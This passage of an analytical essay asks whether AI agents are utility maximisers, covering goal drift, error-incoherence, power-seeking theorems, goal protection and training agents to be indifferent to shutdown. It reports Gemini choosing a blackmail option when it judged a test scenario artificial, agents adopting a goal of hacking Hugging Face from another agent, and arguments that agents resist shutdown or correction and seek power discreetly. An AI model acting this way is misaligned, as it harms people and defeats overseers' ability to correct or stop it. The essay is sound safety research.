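A maximiser also has to keep the same goal throughout a long task. Mazeika and colleagues tested one form of *goal drift*, a gradual change in what a system pursues, by inserting their questions into long records of software engineering work. As they revealed more of the record over ten stages, the models' utilities for seven sampled outcomes hardly changed. Reading unrelated technical text therefore has little effect on the answers, but the test didn't examine whether an agent that has worked on a project for days still pursues the goal it started with.

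Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a related question: when a model fails, does it fail in the same way each time? They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

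error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half averages 10, so its bias is 0, its variance is 9 and its error-incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a probability-based version of this split between bias and variance. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

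The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. This was not only because harder questions take longer. When the researchers split the answers to each question by length, the longer half was more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked one question about being disconnected.

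The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they appeared to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

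Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the variance falls. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 would have an error-incoherence of 25%. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06 would have an error-incoherence of 60%, although it makes a quarter of the error and behaves less randomly.

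Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure supports this only indirectly, because it compares a model's answers with the correct solution to a task, not with any goal the model might have. For example, a student who guesses at exam questions has high error-incoherence but may still badly want to pass. The researchers also believe the objectives in their tasks were well specified, and they worry that if developers specify an objective badly, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models get better at pursuing it.

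Random errors are also easier to reduce. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average over several attempts, so it would need another way to correct its mistakes as it went along.

### What kind of situation the model thinks it is in

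Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour in test scenarios that invited unethical actions. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports that Gemini often recognised a scenario as artificial and behaved badly anyway. The team had another language model read Gemini's written reasoning and classify what kind of situation Gemini thought it was in. Gemini avoided the unethical option when it suspected a trap, but it might conclude that this option was expected if it thought it was in a puzzle, challenge or simulation. In one scenario, an AI with access to blackmail material was about to be deleted. Gemini called the set-up a clear "AI safety sandbox" and added, "This perfectly fits the scenario."

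The essay argues that this is evidence for the self-prediction view, because if Gemini had a utility function, it would have a stable preference between blackmailing a developer and being wiped, whatever the setting. A predictor would instead work out what kind of story it was in and continue it in the most fitting way, and in a story that introduces blackmail material, a character usually uses it.

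But a maximiser with fixed preferences could behave in the same way as its beliefs about the situation change, because blackmailing a fictional person and blackmailing a real one are different outcomes. Suppose a model gives a utility of 1 to playing its expected part in a puzzle, −100 to blackmailing a real person and 0 to refusing. It will choose blackmail whenever it thinks there is less than about a 1% chance that the person is real. If it also dislikes failing tests, it will refuse when it suspects a trap.

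Gemini may also have been trying to do what the experimenter wanted, as its training encourages, and had different ideas about what that was. Or its classification of the scenario may not have caused its choice. Scenarios that look like puzzles probably differ in other ways from those that look like traps, and the written reasoning may only justify a choice the model was going to make anyway, like the explanations people gave for photographs they had not chosen.

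An experiment could separate the first two readings by varying how strongly the plot points towards blackmail while keeping the model equally convinced that the scenario is fictional. A predictor should follow the plot. A maximiser that cares only about real people and its expected score has no reason to respond to the plot, unless it can infer from it what the testers expect. Telling the model how the testers will score each option would remove most of that ambiguity.

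The essay also cites *The Artificial Self*, a study in which an AI assistant with an assigned goal had to choose between taking a harmful action and being shut down. Changing how the instructions described the assistant's identity affected its choices about as much as changing the goal did. As in the fine-tuning experiments on self-descriptions, though, the new description may have changed the model's beliefs rather than its goals.

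Outside the laboratory, an agent may take its goal from whoever instructs it, including another machine. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal. Utilities fitted to those agents' choices between kayaks and poverty rates would probably have been little help in predicting what they would do once they received it. Even if the agents had a stable preference for completing assigned tasks, as a defender of utility functions could say, that preference would explain very little by itself, because the behaviour it produces depends almost entirely on the assignment.

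### What a fitted utility function can show

Shah's construction fits any behaviour after the fact, whereas the utilities fitted by Mazeika and colleagues and by Zhou and Ackerman predicted choices that were not used in the fitting. That is a real finding about the models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees it. The architecture produces a probability for every possible next word, and one can always convert the probabilities at a single choice into utilities. Researchers have to test whether the same utilities account for the next choice.

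Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple formula to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves. The activity therefore contains information about how the model will rank an outcome, but the model has an explicit utility function only if it also uses this information when it acts. Researchers could test this by altering the relevant activity while a model works on Zhou and Ackerman's essays. If the quality of the essays did not change, the information would not be guiding the work.

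The inconsistency of present models is weak evidence about later ones, partly because developers can train it away. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their own test as a training signal for more coherent agents. Either method could make a model's preferences far more consistent, even if greater capability alone would not. Hägele and colleagues give a reason to expect slower progress. More capable models can do a wider range of things, and it is harder to make all of those things serve one objective.

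Models may also become consistent in some areas long before others, as we would expect from Bales's weaker version of the coherence argument. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 passed Ajayi and colleagues' test 90% of the time on questions about life and species, but only 10% on questions about religion. A company that sells agents for long engineering projects has a strong reason to remove contradictions about engineering, but much less reason to look for them about religion.

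## Whether the dangers expected of maximisers depend on a utility function

An agent can have contradictory preferences about religion and still be hard to switch off. Omohundro argued that maximisers would protect themselves, but most of his reasoning requires only that an agent have a goal and some ability to plan.

### What each step needs

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it's off. It also has a reason to get more computers, which would help it play better, and Omohundro warns that it will not particularly care whom it hurts in the process. It has a reason to protect its goal too, since a robot that no longer cared about chess would play less of it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro states each of these drives as a single conditional that doesn't mention a utility function. For example, if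 your goal is to play good chess and more resources help you do that, you should try to get more resources.

They do assume that the robot can foresee the effects of being turned off, and that it carries its goal into new situations, which the tic-tac-toe table could not do. The goal must also extend past the moment of shutdown. A robot that wants only to win its present game has no reason to object to being turned off after the game is over.

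The robot's goal gives it a reason to protect itself. Utilities matter when it has to weigh that goal against something else, because the weights determine how far it will go. Suppose the robot also cares about not damaging property, and a locked door stands between it and its charger. Whether it breaks the door depends on how much it cares about charging and about property. A utility function would settle this, but so would Ngo's drives or a fixed rule that property comes first.

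Even a maximiser will sometimes let its goal change. Omohundro mentions an agent that adds a preference for retribution to its utility function and shows rivals the change so that they believe its threats. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a criminal system might accept law-abiding terms in its utility function to avoid incarceration. Protecting a goal is normally a good way to achieve it, but if the chess robot expects to play 900 more games after such an edit and none if it refuses, it should accept the edit.

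### Counting the goals that favour survival

Omohundro's argument concerns one goal at a time. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a result about the number of goals that favour staying alive. Shah, who described the twitching robot, is a co-author. Their theorem uses reward functions, but its agents pursue reward perfectly, so these reward functions are utility functions in the sense used here.

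Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can choose a cherry or an apple. Assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in every possible order gives six utility functions. The table shows what each of three agents chooses under each function: a maximiser, a minimiser that seeks the lowest utility, and a *satisficer* that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

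| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | apple | ghost or cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | cherry | ghost or apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple | ghost or cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry | ghost or apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | ghost | cherry or apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | ghost | cherry or apple |

The maximiser goes right in four cases out of six. The proof swaps utilities between outcomes. If a utility function makes the ghost the best outcome, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's gives a function that makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's gives one that makes the apple best. So each function under which death is best has two counterparts under which survival is best, whatever the specific utilities are.

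Turner and colleagues define power as the average result an optimal agent could achieve over many goals. If we draw each outcome's utility at random between 0 and 1, a dead Pac-Man gets 1/2 on average, because he has only one outcome. A living one who can choose between two outcomes gets 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With n outcomes to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1). The general theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Designers often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, and for most reward functions it is then optimal to avoid that state.

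The same theorem implies that most such agents would not stay forever in the middle of a room, since that is also one state among many. They might still pass through it, whereas an agent that enters the shutdown state can no longer reach any other state. The result also depends on how we divide the outcomes. If we counted the cherry and the apple as one outcome, "fruit", half of the utility functions would favour the ghost.

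The proof assumes that the world is finite and that the agent can observe it fully and acts optimally. It also counts utility functions without showing which ones engineers will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power. The theorem also allows for the robot that twitches until it falls off a table, which maximises one of the functions in the minority.

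### Agents that do not maximise

The minimiser in the table also avoids the ghost in four cases out of six. The satisficer never prefers the ghost to the fruit. It avoids the ghost for certain in two cases and half the time in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that these agents are all *retargetable*. Their choices depend on some setting, such as a list of utilities, and changing the setting can redirect them from death to other outcomes. If there are enough other outcomes, most settings lead to survival. If survival led to 500 outcomes of the same kind as the ghost, at least 500 times as many settings would favour survival as would favour death.

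The theorem describes only where agents end up. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also counts as retargetable, and it gets fruit two thirds of the time. Calling this agent power-seeking would be strange, because it would not try another route if someone blocked its way to the fruit.

The dangers expected of maximisers come from choosing actions for their consequences, which a satisficer can do without maximising anything. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a character can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose it will die unless it goes down. If its settings rank only the five movements, most settings select one of the other four and the character dies. If they rank the final results, most settings make it go down, because survival makes many more results possible.

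Turner and Tadepalli extend this to training. A weak learning algorithm never leaves the game's first room, whatever the reward. Suppose a better algorithm can explore several rooms, with a key in the first and a sword further on. If the key is worth more, the trained agent may stay in the first room, but swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because people want training methods that work for many tasks. Here the retargetable thing is the training process, and the trained agent need not contain a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli present the step from games to power over people as speculation, and list cases where the results do not apply, including AI systems aligned with human interests.

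### What power predicts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we can expect of a rational agent whose desires were selected at random. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, a bias towards preserving the agent's desires, and some bias towards keeping more choices open. These biases only partly support the usual list of drives. In the Pac-Man example, an agent with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer the ghost to the cherry as the reverse, and survival has an advantage only because there are two fruits.

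*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is somewhat more favourable to the thesis. Tarsney defines an agent as having more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about everything it could in the other, and more. A maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose the situation that gives it more power. Surviving normally gives an agent more power than dying, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had died. If the extra options improve an agent's prospects whatever its goals, as money or computing power might, almost every maximiser will choose them and accept some small risk to get them.

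Real choices are rarely so simple, since taking one path usually closes off another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option 1 lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option 2 lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. If an agent is easy to please, valuing one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, option 1 is worth 1 to it and option 2 is worth 5/6. If it is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, option 1 is worth 1/3 and option 2 is worth 1/2. Neither option simply offers more power, and we can't tell which one an agent will take until we know something about its goals.

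The uncertainty matters less when one option is close to absolute power, which would let an agent bring about nearly anything. Almost every maximiser would want such power, unless it already had excellent prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get much of it. Tarsney also notes that an agent can gain power without taking it from others. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, they all have complete power over the toppings.

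*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. This seems right about the theorems by themselves, but they do show that self-protection is useful for a wide range of goals. An engineer who doesn't know which goal a system has learned can't assume that the goal is one of the exceptions.

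### When an agent protects its goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) tested Omohundro's claim about goal protection on three kinds of maximiser. In its example, an agent that earns reward by playing chess finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to return 1 whatever happens. To add some numbers, suppose the agent would win eight of its next ten games without the rewrite but only one with it, because every move would then have the same utility.

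A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It values the rewrite at 10 and carrying on at 8, so it makes the change. An *ignorant* agent uses its current function but fails to foresee that the rewrite will change how it plays. It expects eight wins either way, so it might make the change by accident. A *realistic* agent uses its current function and foresees the effect. It expects one win if it makes the change and eight if it doesn't, so it leaves its utility function alone.

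Everitt and colleagues prove that the realistic agent changes itself only in ways that are harmless by its original utility function. A maximiser therefore protects its goals only if it anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present utility function. Such an agent will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in the function. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned, the agent would have a reason to stop itself learning. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins.

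The proof uses a utility function, but an agent without one can still judge its future by the standards it holds now. The architect in Ngo's example could refuse a treatment that would make her prefer car parks to cathedrals. She only has to foresee that after the treatment she would never build the cathedral, and to care about that now.

### When an agent protects a self-image

The rival view replaces the utility function with a self-image, the agent's picture of what kind of agent it is. Everitt and colleagues' cases have counterparts on this view. An agent that judges its future by the self-image it will have then would accept any change that left its conduct consistent with its self-image. It might even prefer a self-image that is very easy to live up to. An agent that judges its future by its present self-image would protect that image, and which other changes it resisted would depend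 on what the image contained.

Suppose an agent sees itself as an assistant whose developers may correct it. When they edit its goals, this confirms its self-image, so it has no reason to resist, though it would have reason to resist the same edit from a thief. An agent that sees itself as a defender of forests would resist attempts to make it indifferent to forests, but might let a successor with the same commitment replace it. Hao and Ho's models behaved much like this in hypothetical choices, accepting or rejecting a replacement depending on what they had learned to call "I".

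The two kinds of agent could respond differently to gradual change. If ten small edits would together turn the defender of forests into a manager of sawmills, a realistic maximiser that foresaw the whole series would refuse the first. Ngo suggests that people prefer identities that fit their earlier ones. An agent that applied only this test might accept every edit, because each new identity would be close to the previous one. Such an agent would be easier than the maximiser both to correct and to corrupt.

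Predicting a shutdown doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to prevent it. If a system is certain that people will switch it off at six whatever it does, it is predicting an event it can't affect, like the sunrise. If it could stop them, believing either "they will switch me off" or "I will stop them" might make that prediction come true, so it would need something else to choose between them. A self-image that included accepting shutdown would favour the first prediction, while one drawn from stories about rebellious machines might favour the second. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to call itself conscious did make it object more to deletion.

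However, a harmless self-image may not be enough to remove the danger. An agent that sees itself as someone who always finishes a job can foresee that being switched off would leave the job unfinished, so it has the same reason to resist as the chess robot. Self-prediction removes the danger only if the agent's self-image also limits what the agent will do to keep that image true.

### Would capable agents become maximisers anyway?

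*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* argues that any sufficiently general system will end up with a utility function. A system for one narrow task, such as a calculator, can rely on fixed rules. But the world contains endless new kinds of things, from economies to chess positions, and nobody can supply rules for all of them in advance, so a general system must work out new rules for itself. To tell whether one set of rules is better than another, it needs some measure of success, which the essay identifies with the system's utility function.

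The essay illustrates this with a system that plays platform games. At first it has simple habits, such as jumping when something flies towards it. Then the levels start to vary, and in some of them jumping also fires a shot. The system now has to avoid jumping near fragile vases, and to attack enemies only when there are no spikes above it. With enough combinations it can't memorise a response to each, so it learns to adjust its own habits to serve a goal. Later it starts to plan, by testing these adjustments in a world-model before it acts. Planning works better than habit in unfamiliar places, so training gives planning more and more influence until it controls the whole system.

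The author calls this account highly speculative and expects much of it to be wrong. Its weakest step is the inference that a system that needs a measure of success in each environment will have one measure for all of them. A user gives a decision transformer its target, and a language-model agent can take a new goal from each instruction. Both can judge their progress on each task without a fixed preference between tasks. The measure could also be a threshold, as it is for a satisficer. The author also accepts that a system may define its goal imperfectly in new surroundings and take actions that work against each other, as people do.

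Rewarding systems for results during training is a more concrete reason to expect something like maximisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo and colleagues, 2022) points out that seeking power often leads to outcomes that trainers reward. It reports that language models fine-tuned to maximise their score in games took the most power-seeking actions. Trainers could punish such actions when they see them, but this might teach a system to seek power more discreetly, or only when nobody is watching. This argument does not depend on a theorem about rational preference, and it applies even to a system with several inconsistent goals, as long as seeking power helps with its training tasks.

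Competition may add to the effect through the pressure towards coherence that AI Impacts describes, though nobody knows how strong that pressure is. According to *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, intelligent self-predictors should at least become hard to exploit, even if they approximate maximisers only with enough computing power. Like Demski's procrastinating agent, a self-predictor could be hard to exploit without pursuing any outcome very forcefully.

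### Character as an alternative

An agent might avoid seizing power because it objects to doing so, much as an honest person won't lie even to prevent two other lies. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seizing power would override the usual incentives to seize it, but thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider an attraction to power just as likely. Developers do know something about a system's preferences, because they choose what it trains on. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* concludes that alignment depends as much on the identities people help AI systems to build as on the goals they give them.

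Omohundro considered a design of this sort in his talk and rejected it. He expects that a machine given a revulsion to changing its own code would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve if changing the code would still help it achieve its goals. It might build another machine to do the work, or run a modified program on top of the original one. This is a serious objection to adding one aversion to a system whose other motives all oppose it, but a weaker objection to a character that affects the whole system. Someone who values honesty doesn't usually hire a person to lie for her, because she would see that as dishonest too. An AI system would need to recognise such workarounds as readily as she does, including ones its developers never thought of.

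Its character would also have to survive further training. If planning replaces habit, a persona that a language model learned from human writing might be one of the habits replaced. Heavy training for results could then change what the system does while leaving the persona's way of speaking intact. But planning also needs a goal, and the persona might provide it, in which case greater capability would make the system better at acting in character. We can't tell from the experiments on self-descriptions which of these to expect, because they mostly examined what models say and choose without making them much more capable.

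### Training agents to have no preference about shutdown

Thornley would leave an agent's goals in place and remove only its preference about when it stops. Suppose an agent collects coins until someone shuts it down. Among runs of the same length, it should prefer more coins. Between a shorter run and a longer one, it should have a preferential gap, so that adding a coin to the longer run creates no preference, just as adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg created none. If the agent were indifferent, the extra coin would give it a reason to delay shutdown.

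To see how this could prevent resistance, suppose a short run yields three coins, a long run yields ten, and the two are equally likely. By spending one coin, the agent can interfere with the off switch and make the long run 90% likely. A maximiser that values only coins would do it, because its expected total would rise from 6.5 to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3. Thornley's agent compares runs of the same length. If it pays, it gets two coins instead of three in a short run, and nine instead of ten in a long one. It is worse off in both cases, so it leaves the switch alone. This reasoning doesn't rule out resistance that requires no sacrifice, though there may be few real examples of that.

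Thornley and colleagues tested a way of training such agents in small simulated grids, where pressing a button delays the end of a run. They scored each run by the share of the available coins that the agent collected, so a long run could earn no more than a short one. The agent played each grid several times, and its reward fell when it repeated a run length. If each repeat halved the reward, an agent that collected every coin in two long runs would earn 1 and then 0.5, while one that collected every coin in one long run and one short run would earn 1 both times. The agent could not remember its earlier runs, so its best policy was to choose a length at random.

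The trained agents chose between lengths nearly at random and still collected coins effectively whichever length they chose. Agents trained in the usual way almost always picked the same length. An ordinary numerical reward can therefore produce an agent that pursues a goal well without consistently trying to keep running. But these agents had no information about people or off switches, and choosing at random between two routes is much easier than leaving a switch alone when a clever plan would involve disabling it. A more capable agent might also come to fill its preference gaps, though Wentworth and Thornley disagree about this.
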